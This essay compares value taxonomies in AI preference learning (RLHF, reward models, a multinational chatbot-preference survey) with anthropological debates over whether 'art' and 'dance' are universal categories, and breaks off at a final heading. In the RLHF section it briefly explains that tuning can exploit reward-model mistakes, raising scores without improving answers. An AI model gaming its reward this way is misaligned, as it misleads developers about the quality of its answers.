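# Western Value Categories in AI Preference Learning, and What Ethnographers Found with "Art" and "Dance"

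## How a list of values enters AI training, and why "art" and "dance" are the comparison

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's choices between its answers. Developers use it to turn a language model, a program that predicts text, into a chatbot whose replies people find helpful and acceptable. The people choosing disagree about many things, so some researchers sort the choices by the values they seem to express. They usually take their list of values from psychology or political science. A list like this, fixed before anyone collects or labels the data, is called a value taxonomy.

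Scholars designed the best-known value lists to apply everywhere. Anthropologists have encountered a similar ambition with the categories "art" and "dance". Ethnographers, who study societies up close, found that many peoples have no general word for either, and that using those words to describe what people there are doing can distort it. A value taxonomy might similarly distort the values of a culture that divides them differently.

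A survey of chatbot users shows how that could happen. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers to everyday requests. One request was "Help me talk to my mom." The first answer advised respect and deference, saying that a parent deserves obedience and gratitude, and warned against confrontation. The second recommended being open about one's feelings while respecting the mother's boundaries. The third treated the conversation as a problem to solve by identifying the issues, gathering information and weighing solutions. The fourth was the model's default reply, written without any instruction about values.

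The researchers had labelled the first answer "traditional", the second "balanced" and the third "secular-rational". Participants scored 0 for picking the first, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the third. Each person saw 20 of the 60 requests, and their average score on the relevant ones became their position between traditional and secular-rational values. The main analysis left out choices of the default reply.

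Suppose a participant in India picks the first answer. She may believe that children owe their parents obedience, she may have liked the tone, or she may think that deference is what works with her mother. Her choice is recorded as 0 in every case, even though the last reason is a form of problem-solving, which is at the opposite end of the scale. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the answers on grounds other than the labelled values. If a participant simply liked a certain tone, more requests will tend to average that out. But more requests will not help if she doesn't see respect for a parent and good sense about a quarrel as opposites, because the fault is then in the scale, where they are at opposite ends.

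### From a choice to a trained model

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual training procedure, which has the same name and is usually shortened to RLHF. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and fine-tunes it on good answers that people have written. Such answers are slow and expensive to produce, and for something like politeness there is often no single correct one. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, so the developer has one or more models produce candidate responses to a prompt and asks a rater which she prefers.

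Liu and colleagues take their example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts which response people will prefer. It assigns each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number, $r(x,y)$. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, is that the chance of a rater preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

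$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers the first is one half. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would leave the chances the same. The scores don't show why a rater chose one response over the other.

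In the last stage the developer tunes the chatbot to produce responses with high scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the chatbot's probabilities of giving each response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for those of the model before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. Without the penalty, tuning can exploit mistakes in the reward model and raise its scores without improving the answers. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and tune the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers of commercial systems usually repeat the stages, revising the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies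 as they go.

This procedure doesn't require a list of values, so a taxonomy enters only where someone adds one. The reward model receives texts and choices, and neither "traditional" nor "secular-rational" appears in the formulas.

### Five places where a list can enter

The earliest point is when the candidate responses are written. For their survey, Zhang and colleagues asked a language model for four short answers to each request, reflecting different perspectives on a named value dimension, and then picked three by hand. They did this for four dimensions per request and kept one dimension, looking for answers that were clearly distinct and equally plausible. The request about the mother could therefore have become a test of individualism against collectivism, or of views on gender roles. Its default reply carries the label "individual". A rater can choose only among the answers she sees,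 and Zhang and colleagues compare her to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but has to pick between an apple and a banana. For Community Alignment, the public dataset they later collected, they asked the model for answers with diverse values without naming a dimension.

Researchers can also use a list of values to write the questions they ask raters. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) showed people a situation, such as the use of an AI assistant in healthcare, and 56 values from Schwartz's theory, among them "Wealth", "Freedom" and "Honoring of Parents and Elders". People rated from −2 to 2 whether the assistant should align with each value, or marked the value as irrelevant. The researchers used the ratings to measure how far people and models agree, and did not train a chatbot on them. If a developer did train one on such ratings, the list would shape the result,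 because respondents can reject a listed value but cannot add one. The survey did, however, include open questions about what an AI should uphold.

In labelling, a person or a model decides which value a text expresses, after the text has been written or the choice made. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which read a definition of both poles and two responses, then picked the more secular-rational response. In one set of experiments, they took the prompts and responses from PRISM and replaced the original raters' choices with GPT-4o's. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had seven language models vote on the category of each text. When the vote was too close, the models voted again with "neutral" as an option, and a text that most of them called neutral received no further label.

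The list affects users most directly when it is a training target, because it then shapes what they read. Zhang and colleagues tuned models toward each pole of their two dimensions in turn, to learn what the different sets of candidates could teach. They say they do not advocate deploying such models. Kim and colleagues' method steers a model's answers toward a value the developer names, at a strength the developer sets.

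The last place a list of values can enter is evaluation. Kim and colleagues score an answer on a given value from −10 to 10 by ranking it against texts that already have scores. Zhang and colleagues placed the answers of 21 language models on the same two dimensions as their human participants. A list used only for evaluation doesn't change the model, but it determines which shortcomings the developer sees. In the tuning experiments of Zhang and colleagues, one judge both picked the preferred responses and graded the tuned models. That design is sensible for comparing sets of candidates, which was their aim. But because the same definition is used for both tuning and grading, a high grade shows that a model has learned the judge's definition, whether or not that definition fits anyone's values.

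### Three lists of values

Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defines values in *Basic Human Values* as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He published the theory in 1992 and credits it with hundreds of later studies (Schwartz 2012). He derives ten values from three requirements that all people face: their biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of their groups. The ten values are self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources), security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others), tradition (respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion), benevolence (care for the people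 one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

The ten values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Achievement lies opposite benevolence, for example, because pursuing your own success makes it harder to look after others. The circle is summarised by two axes, one running from openness to change to conservation and the other from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. Schwartz intends the list to include every core value that cultures recognise, and reports support for the circle from samples in 67 nations. He holds that people may rank the values very differently, but that the values conflict in the same ways. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience the conflict between openness and conservation.

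The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived their two dimensions from survey answers. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries how important God is in their lives, whether abortion or homosexuality can be justified, how proud they are of their nation, and much else. Inglehart and Welzel ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, on a subset of the questions. One dimension runs from traditional values (religion, parent-child ties, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational values, which place less weight on all of these. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security and go with low trust and tolerance, to self-expression values, which favour environmental protection, tolerance of foreigners and of gay people, gender equality and a say in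 public decisions. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), "human belief systems boil down to these two major dimensions" of difference between cultures. A recent version of the map covers 111 countries and societies, the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft reports. Zhang and colleagues used these dimensions, which were developed to compare societies, to describe what one person wants from a chatbot.

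Moral Foundations Theory is narrower because it covers only moral concerns and leaves out goals such as pleasure or success. It sorts those concerns into a few foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed an early version in 2004. They drew on the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who had argued from his research in India that moral thinking there includes community and divinity as well as individual rights. Haidt, Jesse Graham and others later developed the theory and an accompanying questionnaire. The number of foundations has varied. Haidt later proposed adding liberty, and Shen and colleagues describe AI researchers as testing models against a fixed set of six.

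The deferential answer about the mother falls under a different value on each of the three lists, so a developer's choice of list determines which other answers this answer is grouped with. On the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, it is traditional. Schwartz separates tradition, which is submission to customs and ideas, from conformity, which is submission to people one deals with often, such as parents. On his list, the answer expresses conformity. Under Moral Foundations Theory, it would most likely count as authority.

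### Insider and outsider categories

Anthropologists call a researcher's categories "etic" and those of the people she studies "emic." *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota 2020) traces the terms to the linguist Kenneth Pike, who introduced them in the 1950s by analogy with speech sounds. A linguist can write down the sounds of every language in one phonetic alphabet, but speakers ignore many of the differences it records. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the *r* in "great" differently but take it for the same sound. Both treat *r* and *l* as different sounds, so "rip" and "lip" are different words to them.

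Pike extended the contrast from sounds to behaviour in general. An outsider (etic) category is one that a researcher devises in advance to compare cultures. An insider (emic) category is one that the people themselves use, knowingly or not, to mark which differences are significant. In Pike's example of a family meal, an outsider may record that several people ate together in the morning, while the family would say they had breakfast. By his definition, every value taxonomy is a set of outsider categories.

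That does not make it wrong. The anthropologist Marvin Harris, who argued with Pike about these terms for years, had studied cattle farmers in southern India. They told him that they fed male and female calves alike, but the figures showed that male calves were much more likely to die. The farmers had no use for male draught animals and their religion forbade slaughter, so Harris concluded that they were starving the male calves, which he could not have learned from their own account.

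Pike gave outsider categories no special standing because he regarded them as the insider categories of one more community, that of scholars. Harris answered that scientific categories are justified when they lead to general theories that others can check, whether or not the people described would accept the categories. If a value list included "secular-rational", a follower of Pike would treat the term as survey researchers' vocabulary and ask what, if anything, it corresponds to in a given place, while a follower of Harris would ask what it predicts.

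### Missing words, and three kinds of misfit

A statement such as "they have no dance" can mean that a society lacks a word, a concept or a practice, and a society may lack any of these without lacking the others. English has no everyday word for the day after tomorrow, as German does with *übermorgen*, but English speakers understand the idea. They also have the word "duel" and know what it means, though they no longer fight duels. A practice can also exist without a separate concept. Karampampas (2025), in *Dance*, gives the example of classical Greece, where *orchesis* meant music, song and bodily movement as an inseparable whole. People moved to music, but dance by itself was not a meaningful idea.

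For values, the lack of a word is the easiest of the three to establish and perhaps the least informative, because hardly anyone outside a university, whether in Paris or Jakarta, would call themselves "secular-rational".

Karampampas warns that to speak of dance "risks profoundly misinterpreting the activities we try to analyse". He still uses a working definition, roughly purposeful and socially patterned movement without words, on the condition that the people who perform the movement recognise it as dance. His entry gives examples of three ways a category can fail to fit.

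A category may split what people treat as one thing. The sixteenth-century Mixtec people of Jamiltepec, in what is now Mexico, had a single word, *yaa*, for dance, games and music, which they always performed together. The imagined participant sees deference as the sensible way to settle a quarrel, and the value labels would split that single idea between opposite poles.

A category may also merge things that people keep separate. Arabic has *raqs* for the dancing that foreigners call belly dance, *dabke* for collective line dances, and *samāʿ* for listening and moving to music in Sufi ritual, while English calls all of them "dance". Zhang and colleagues gave their judge a definition of traditional values that covers religion, family ties, obedience to authority and national pride. A devout person who distrusts her government would have a single position on that scale.

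A category may also take one culture's typical case as the standard. Western writers long measured other people's dances against ballet, which grew out of the courts of Renaissance Italy and France. This is harder to spot with values, because the typical case can look like common sense. Another request in the survey was "I'm very tired. Can I skip my exercise today?" The answer labelled traditional tells the user to push through the fatigue, and the one labelled secular-rational recommends a day of rest. In a community that keeps a weekly day of rest by religious law, the labels might well be reversed.

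## Fieldwork: societies without a general word for "art" or "dance"

Two of the examples above, the Mixtec *yaa* in sixteenth-century Jamiltepec and the Greek *orchesis* in classical Athens, rely on how people used a word long ago rather than on fieldwork. That use can show that one word covered several activities, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could think about the dancing by itself. The Greek case has some present-day support, since Karampampas finds much the same union of music, song and movement in many Greek folk dances today.

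On festive occasions, the Ambonwari of Papua New Guinea hold *yamɨn siria*, which lasts all night in somebody's house. People sing, dance, tell stories and decorate their bodies, and all of it relates to the natural world and the spirits. The event keeps the memory of the ancestors alive and gives young people a chance to flirt, and people may also use it to settle old disputes. Someone who came to record "the dance" would film the moving bodies and probably treat the stories as breaks in the dancing and the decoration as costume.

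The English word "dance" separates the Mixtec movement from the games, the Greek movement from the singing, and the Ambonwari movement from most of what the night is for. It also groups the movement in Sufi *samāʿ* with other kinds of dancing, while leaving out the listening to music that the Arabic word also covers. Arabic is the weakest of the four cases as evidence of a missing general word, though, because *raqs* is already fairly broad and differs from "dance" mostly in borderline cases.

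### Tonga, and "structured movement systems"

The American anthropologist Adrienne Kaeppler spent much of her career on this problem, mainly in the Polynesian kingdom of Tonga. She began with the ordinary English word "dance". Her 1967 doctoral thesis, *The structure of Tongan dance*, sorts Tongan dance into six genres by their movements, music, poetry and occasion. An English speaker would not count the last three as part of the dancing. In *La danza y el concepto de estilo*, the Spanish version of a 2001 essay, Kaeppler (2003) argues that the concept English speakers call "dance" is far from universal, and that researchers cannot simply apply it to other societies.

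Tongans perform their dances as *faiva*, a word that covers much more than dance. Pond (2021), in her 1995 doctoral thesis *Faiva*, uses it for the dances, martial arts and sports, on land and in the water, that Tongans exhibit on festival grounds as trials of skill. Tongan scholars also class surfing as *faiva*, together with poetry, music and *haka*, the word they translate as "dance". They list *faiva* alongside *tufunga*, which includes boat-building and tattooing, and *nimamea‘a*, which includes bark-cloth making and mat-weaving. So Tongans can single out dancing, but the broader category they put it in includes surfing and martial arts, where an English speaker might expect painting and sculpture.

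The best-known Tongan genre is probably *lakalaka*, in which performers sing poetry and move to it. Tongans have performed it at royal weddings, birthdays and coronations since the late nineteenth century, and the words and gestures honour the monarch and the chiefs. Kaeppler argued, in an essay that the music-research blog Bibliolore summarises, that a viewer who knows the conventions of movement and dress still cannot fully understand a *lakalaka* without knowing Tongan politics, history and shared values. In 1971, Pond's villagers were rehearsing a dance that they regarded partly as a feudal duty to the aristocracy. They were reluctant to do it but did not want to lose their reputation as the island's leading dancers, and they put it ahead of every other task.

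Kaeppler and others came to prefer the term "structured movement system" for any body of movement that a group organises by shared rules, such as a ballroom dance, a martial art, a ritual or a sign language. The researcher starts from the movement and then finds out how the group divides it up, instead of deciding in advance which parts are dance.

Her method extends the comparison with speech sounds that gave Pike the terms "emic" and "etic". A kineme, like a distinct sound in a language, is the smallest movement that people in a tradition treat as different from another, and it means nothing alone. Dancers combine kinemes, often several at once, into morphokinemes, the smallest units that make sense as movement in that tradition. Morphokinemes make up motifs, which the people themselves recognise and talk about. A motif for the upper body and one for the lower body may together form a choreme,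 and choremes make up a dance. At every level, the people of the tradition decide what counts as the same movement, so the researcher has to learn this from them.

The first European visitors to Hawaii mistakenly described the hula as a hornpipe because the dancers swayed their hips as English hornpipe dancers did. They were focusing on the wrong part of the body, since the lower body mostly keeps time in Polynesian dance. Diettrich and Stepputat, in *Engaging the Visual in Dance and Music*, report Kaeppler's view of the hula dancer as a storyteller who extends sung poetry with complex movements of the hands and arms. Robert Louis Stevenson, who did not know the stories, called hula "the most dull of man's inventions".

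Ann Hutchinson Guest, an expert in dance notation, thought that an observer could identify the style of a dance by recording the large and small differences between movements. Kaeppler disagreed, arguing that a notator can write down every difference and still not know which ones matter to the dancers.

English speakers have the same trouble within their own culture, though they rarely notice. Kaeppler gives the example of a *Star Trek* episode in which Data, an android, asks the ship's doctor to teach him to dance. She teaches him tap. When he thanks her and says that he can now dance at a wedding, she has to explain that people do not do that sort of dancing at weddings, and she starts again with a waltz. The word "dance" covers two quite different systems of movement, and she cannot give him a good reason for grouping them together.

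Some anthropologists who accept that "dance" may not fit other cultures still call their field the anthropology of dance, because they find "anthropology of human movement" clumsy and mostly study dancing rather than martial arts or sign languages. Kaeppler herself kept using "dance" in her titles.

### Ballet as an ethnic dance

In *Ballet as Ethnic Dance* (1970), Keali'inohomoku criticized a different mistake, which people can make even about a society that has a word for dance. An anthropologist trained in Western dance, she had reread the leading Western writers on the subject in one intense stretch. They claimed that "primitive" dancers had no technique yet perfect control of their bodies, and that their dances were both spontaneous and purposeful.

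She compared this picture with the Hopi of northern Arizona, whose February bean dances she had watched in five villages during the winters of 1965 and 1968. Hopi dances were immaculately organised and never frenzied. The Hopi did not dance at births, marriages or deaths, although writers had claimed that people always dance on these occasions. They did not customarily name choreographers, which outsiders took to mean that the dances had no authors. But they knew exactly who had introduced a change and why, and freely discussed whether it was an improvement. They cared about the whole event, including the many women who took part without dancing, and not only the rhythmic movement.

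She then examined ballet in the same way, as an ethnic dance. Anthropologists call something "ethnic" when it belongs to a group with common descent, language and, above all, cultural tradition. Ballet has a raised stage behind an arch, a performance of about two hours in three parts, curtain calls and a French vocabulary. Its plots often involve unrequited love, sorcery and mistaken identity. Swans and roses are suitable subjects, but yams, pigs and crocodiles are not, though people elsewhere esteem some of these animals and dance about them. Ballet audiences admire a man lifting a woman into the air, but some societies would be shocked to see him touch her thighs. The ballet *Koshare* was based on a Hopi story, but the dancers' silhouettes still looked like ballet and nothing like a Hopi dance.

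The dance writer La Meri had objected that ballet could not be ethnic because several quite different nations had created it. Keali'inohomoku answered that those nations shared a European tradition, and that ballet in Japan or Korea was a borrowed, foreign form.

Part of this is true by definition. As she says herself, every dance is ethnic if the word only means that a dance belongs to some culture. Her lists are more informative, because they identify conventions that ballet's admirers had stopped seeing as conventions. She did not claim that the Hopi, or anyone else, lacked dance, and she cites a scholar of Japanese and Mandarin who assured her that both languages have old words for it. He was responding to the critic Lincoln Kirstein's claim that people everywhere had the idea of tension in mind when they invented words for dancing. The Japanese and Chinese words don't contain that idea,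 and her own tense, Western-trained posture was a handicap when she tried other people's dances. Many cultures can have a category while the people who write about it still judge it by their own version.

### The European category of fine art is recent too

The historian of philosophy Paul Oskar Kristeller argued in *The Modern System of the Arts* (1951–52) that Europeans settled on painting, sculpture, architecture, music and poetry as a single group, "the fine arts", only in the eighteenth century. The Greek *techne* and the Latin *ars* covered skills of all kinds, including medicine and carpentry. Medieval scholars classed music with arithmetic and astronomy, while painters belonged to craft guilds. The French writer Charles Batteux published an influential version of the modern grouping in 1746. Larry Shiner, in *The Invention of Art* (2001), added that Europeans came to distinguish the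 artist from the artisan in the same century.

Allan (2022), in *The very idea of art*, prefers an earlier date. Following the French novelist André Malraux, he traces the idea to Renaissance Italy, where painters from Giotto onwards began to create an imaginary world that people admired instead of venerating. The dates differ partly because Kristeller asks when the arts became one group, while Allan asks when pictures took on a new purpose. On either account, medieval Europe had sculpture, poetry and music without "art" in the modern sense. Allan adds that no art museum anywhere admitted African, Hindu or Pacific works before about 1900, though curators knew such objects well, because they did not regard them as art.

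Allan also makes the much bigger claim that the great majority of cultures had no concept of art, with Greece and Rome as debatable exceptions. He supports this mainly by arguing that people made these objects for other purposes, often religious ones. But someone who carves an ancestor figure for a ritual may also care a great deal about carving it well. Philosophers such as Denis Dutton and Dominic Lopes have raised similar objections.

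Japan acquired a word for art in 1872, when officials translating the German programme for the coming world exhibition in Vienna coined *bijutsu* from the characters for "beauty" and "technique". A note explained that in the West this meant music, painting, sculpture, poetry and the like. The word later narrowed to the visual arts. Satō Dōshin's *Modern Japanese Art and the Meiji State* describes how the government built exhibitions, schools and museums around the new category. In 1882 the painter Koyama Shōtarō argued that calligraphy was not *bijutsu*, and the critic Okakura Kakuzō rejected his arguments. Japanese people had collected and ranked calligraphy for centuries, but twenty years earlier, without the category, they could hardly have debated whether it was art.

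Japanese already had its own old word for dance, so a language can have one of these general words without the other. Within a generation, Japanese artists had adopted the foreign category *bijutsu* and were defending their work in its terms. People asked today about "art", or about an imported word for a value, may therefore be repeating what they learned at school.

Susan Vogel's *Baule: African Art, Western Eyes* (1997) draws together the art historian's fieldwork among the Baule of Côte d'Ivoire, whose objects museums had long accepted as great art. The Baule have no word that matches the English word "art". Museums put Baule figures under bright lights for visitors to gaze at, while Baule owners often keep them in a private room and seldom look at them for long. A figure may represent its owner's spouse in the other world, and women must never see certain sacred masks. Yet even without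 the word or the habit of display, Baule people judged carvings, and Vogel had recorded in an earlier study what they found beautiful in carved figures and why.

### What the outside words hid

Fratto (1978), in *Undefining art*, wanted anthropologists to drop the concept of art because she thought it led to endlessly misleading ethnography. One of her examples is a headrest from Tikopia, a small Polynesian island. A man who makes and uses one distinguishes himself from women and protects the sacredness of his head, and he also enjoys having a beautiful object. The Nuba of Sudan mark their bodies to show clan, physical condition and ritual status, and the same marks make the body beautiful. An ethnographer who classifies the headrest and the markings as "art" records their beauty but leaves out their other purposes. Fratto complained that textbooks did this in a half-hearted chapter on art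 near the end.

She thought the Pakot, a people of East Africa, had a better idea: people make things and, where they can, make them beautiful. She therefore proposed replacing "art" with "work", meaning all human making, from painting a picture to cooking a meal or planting a field. Her examples are more convincing than this proposal. "Work" is also an outsider category, and she gives no sign that the Tikopia or the Nuba would divide things that way. She says openly that her position is political. She wanted ordinary people in the West to take pleasure in what they make, and artists to stop thinking of themselves as a class apart.

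Western observers often overlooked the skill in other societies' dances. In *Survey of Australian Literature on Aboriginal Dancing*, Drid Williams, a dancer who became an anthropologist, singles out a 1973 article by a trained notator who described dancing as something that came "naturally" to Aboriginal people. Williams suspected that the writer had seen no mirrors, pianos or ballet barres and had concluded that nobody taught the dances. Ethnographers had documented complex ways of learning them. Williams compares the mistake to the old European belief that African peoples had no law because they had no courts. In West Africa, where outsiders also called the dancing natural, a Kple priestess trains for seven years in singing, dancing and drumming.

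The same article was presented as an account of "Australian Aboriginal Dance" but mainly described six dances of four northern peoples. Williams remarks that nobody writes about "American dancing" as though jazz, ballet, tap and square dancing were one thing. Languages also divide the body into parts differently, so what a Western notator records as the movement of one part may be something else to the dancer.

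### How much a fieldworker can know

John Blacking, a British anthropologist who studied the music and dance of the Venda in southern Africa, applied this kind of criticism to himself. *Movement and Meaning* (Blacking, 1983) distinguishes behaviour, which anyone can see, from action, which includes what people mean by it. Someone who only describes the movements of a dance is like a psychologist watching pedestrians pass each other at a crossing. Blacking had filmed Venda dances and had a trained notator write them down, but he called his analysis deficient because he had never asked the dancers how they understood the separate sequences or what they intended by them.

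Learning to dance does not fully solve the problem either. Blacking thought that a researcher may satisfy local judges and still feel the movements differently, because she grew up with other postures and gestures.

Good fieldwork is the best evidence of how people in one place classify what they do. An ethnographer can hear which events share a name, see who may take part, and notice when people correct her. But she can't learn from one place how often an English word like "dance" fails elsewhere. Blacking wrote that "many societies" have no concept of dance, which is not a count. Ethnographers don't choose their field sites at random, and writers who collect examples tend to pick those where the English word fits poorly. Languages like Japanese, in which "dance" translates well enough, therefore seldom appear.

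It is harder to show that a concept is missing than that a word is. If people always sing, play music and dance together and have one word for it, they may not think of dance by itself, or they may have no reason to mention it separately. To tell which is true, an ethnographer would have to look for signs that people treat the movement separately without naming it. They might, for example, criticise a performer's steps but praise her singing, or teach the two at different times. In Tonga the separate words exist, and in the Baule case Vogel recorded the judgements. The short accounts of *yaa* and *yamɨn siria* include no such evidence. An anthropologist has reported that the Northern Aché of Paraguay have no dancing at all, but that report concerns the practice rather than the word.

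### Defining dance in order to compare it

Anthropologists still defined dance. Keali'inohomoku spent seven years on her definition, which required a human body to move through space in a given form and style, with rhythmic movements that the performer deliberately selects and controls. Both the performer and the onlookers of the group also had to recognise the result as dance. She limited dance to humans because she saw no reason to believe that birds or apes intend to dance. The recognition requirement was crucial for comparing societies, because it excludes activities that look like dancing to a visitor but that the participants consider a sport or a ritual.

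Karampampas uses a stricter working definition of dance, which goes back to one the anthropologist Judith Lynne Hanna gave in 1979. Under this definition, the movement should differ from ordinary physical activity and have aesthetic value in itself, and the society should have standards for what is appropriate and who is good at it.

The recognition condition, which both definitions share, is difficult to apply in the cases that made it necessary. If people have no word for dance, it is hard to say what recognising something "as dance" would mean. A strict reading implies that the sixteenth-century Mixtec had no dance, which seems too strong for people who moved to music at their festivals. A looser reading would require only that people regard this kind of movement as a distinct activity, whatever they call it. Whether the Mixtec had dance would then depend on whether they ever distinguished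 such movement from the games. Under either reading, the condition mainly obliges researchers to ask how people see their own activities, and does less to settle cases. A similar condition for a list of values would require that people accept "traditional" as a fair description of what they chose.

Blacking went further and treated Western theories of dance as "ethno-theories", meaning theories local to one part of the world. He wanted scholars to set them beside others, such as the *Natya Shastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on performance, and build a general theory from all of them. He assumed that dancing grew out of capacities all human beings share and so thought there was something general to explain, but he denied that anyone yet knew what it was.

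In *Has Dance Become Definable?*, Bakka, Kunej and colleagues (2025) debate a definition of dance that leaves out recognition. Egil Bakka, the Norwegian dance researcher who proposes it, thinks scholars know too little about the world's dancing to define it as a cultural phenomenon. A dictionary can record how people use a word in only one language at a time, and even the German *Tanz*, the French *danse* and the Norwegian *dansen* differ in use. He therefore starts from biology. The cognitive biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch had divided human rhythmic ability into three parts: picking out a beat from a complicated pattern of sound, matching movement to that beat, and using it to produce a further pattern of movement. Fitch found no convincing evidence of such musical behaviour in other animals. Bakka accepts this and defines dance as rhythmic behaviour in which people synchronise movement to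 pulses of sound, with sound and movement about equally important to perception.

A researcher could apply this definition anywhere without asking what people call the activity, so it is the kind of outsider category that Harris defended. It counts a Sufi who moves in time to the music as dancing, even if he would never use the word. It also excludes much contemporary stage dance, which deliberately separates the movement from the music, even if the audience considers it dance. Bakka accepts this exclusion, though he thinks that dancing without music often keeps an internal pulse and may derive from the same ability.

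## Arguments over whether a missing word means a missing thing

Keali'inohomoku counted a movement as dance only if the people concerned recognised it as dance, whereas Bakka would count it whatever they call it. Philosophers have disagreed about art in much the same way. Their dispute is mostly about an inference that writers on other cultures often leave half-stated:

1. These people have no word for art.
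2. So they have no concept of art.
3. So they have no art.
4. So an outsider who describes their carvings or songs as art describes them falsely.

Each "so" relies on an assumption that someone could reject.

### From no word to no concept

The weakest step is the inference from a missing word to a missing concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* points out that people without a word for art may still have the concept, or one that largely overlaps with it. They may also have a word that a dictionary search would miss. For example, Plato and Aristotle discussed poetry, sculpture, painting and music under the heading of *mimesis*, or imitation, rather than *techne*, the Greek word whose breadth Kristeller pointed to.

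Xhignesse (2018), in *Fake Views*, reports that the philosopher James Young checked Kristeller's evidence and found that Kristeller had repeatedly misread it. For example, Kristeller took Plato to count the imitation of animal noises among the arts, but Plato was only arguing that people do not name animals by imitating their noises. Batteux credited Aristotle with the grouping that Kristeller thought was new in the eighteenth century.

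Some anthropologists have extended the inference from art to beauty. Joanna Overing, who studied the Piaroa of Venezuela, argued that aesthetics is a Western notion. Alfred Gell argued that Western aesthetics is no more suited to studying other cultures than one religion's theology is to studying other religions. Elizabeth Burns Coleman calls Overing's argument "possibly one of the worst arguments ever presented", because Overing confuses aesthetics with fine art and then explains a Piaroa concept of beauty.

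### Dutton's reply

Denis Dutton's essay "But They Don't Have Our Concept of Art" (2000) answers the objection in its title. Dutton was a philosopher in New Zealand who had lived with carvers on the Sepik River in Papua New Guinea, as Dissanayake recalls in *Denis Dutton Appreciation of the Man and Discussion of the work*. He thought other peoples plainly do have art, and that scholars miss this because they compare it with the wrong part of their own tradition.

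Dutton criticized, among others, Lynn Hart's account of the *jyonti* paintings of Uttar Pradesh in northern India. Hart had argued that their aesthetic principles differ in kind from Western ones, because the images come from religion and myth and the painters make them mainly for ritual use. Dutton replied that the same is true of much Western art. He also thought Hart had assumed that the Western equivalent must be paintings just because the makers use paint, when the closer equivalents are household crafts and the things a bride's family makes for her dowry.

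Shiner held that small-scale societies lack fine art in the Western sense partly because they have no museums or concert halls to keep art apart from the rest of life. In *On the question "do tribal societies have our concept of art?"*, Leddy (2013) answers that many of these societies have sacred places and times that set things apart in a similar way.

Dutton also complained that scholars had stopped arguing for their view. The art historian Sidney Kasfir wrote in 1992 that it was "too well known to discuss here" that Africans do not see their masks and carvings as art in the current Western sense. *Mythologies of tribal art* (Dutton, 2010) treated the phrase as a symptom of a new mythology. But Kasfir agreed with Dutton about the double standard. She criticised Western scholars for explaining other people's works by their religious and political uses while ignoring the same uses of Western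 art.

To show what the arts have in common, Dutton (2002), in *Aesthetic Universals*, lists seven features:

- a skill that people admire
- pleasure in the thing apart from its use
- a recognisable style
- some local language of criticism
- the imitation of real or imagined experience
- a special occasion or setting
- an imaginative experience for maker and audience

He adds that every one of them also occurs outside art. Athletes display skill, passport photographs imitate, and weddings are special occasions. No single feature is enough to make a practice art, but he finds it hard to imagine a practice with most of them that was not art in some sense. The list can also help researchers look for art where a museum curator wouldn't. The Dinka, cattle herders of the Nile region, have no developed tradition of carving, but they are connoisseurs of the markings on their cattle.

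Dutton explained the overlap by a shared human nature. He cited, among other evidence, a ten-country poll by the artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid, in which people widely liked blue, realistic landscapes with water, trees and animals. The philosopher Arthur Danto suspected that people got this taste from calendars, which many of the Kenyans polled had at home. Dutton asked in return why calendars everywhere show such scenes. His question is fair, but it can't be answered from the poll, because everyone polled might already have seen the calendars.

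In his later book *The Art Instinct*, Dutton extended the list to twelve features, adding novelty, individual expression, emotion, intellectual challenge, and a place in a tradition. The philosopher John Valentine objects that much of this list is praise for art rather than a description of it. People use the word "art" in both ways. An archaeologist who reports finding "tools, clothes and artworks" is describing objects, while someone who calls his mother's couscous a work of art is complimenting her cooking. Valentine says an object with all twelve features would be great art, yet the Museum of Bad Art collects works that are clearly art even though they are bad.

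This objection is partly mistaken, because Dutton wrote that anything with all twelve features must be art, not that art must have all twelve. A bad painting can qualify with fewer. But he did not say how many are enough, which matters when the list is applied to other cultures. If novelty and individual expression count towards being art, a tradition that values exact repetition by unnamed performers will look less like art than one that resembles the art of nineteenth-century Paris. Monseré (2012), in *Non-Western Art and the Concept of Art*, argues that a theory of art cannot simply start from "our" traditions and extend them to other cultures.

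### Art without the concept

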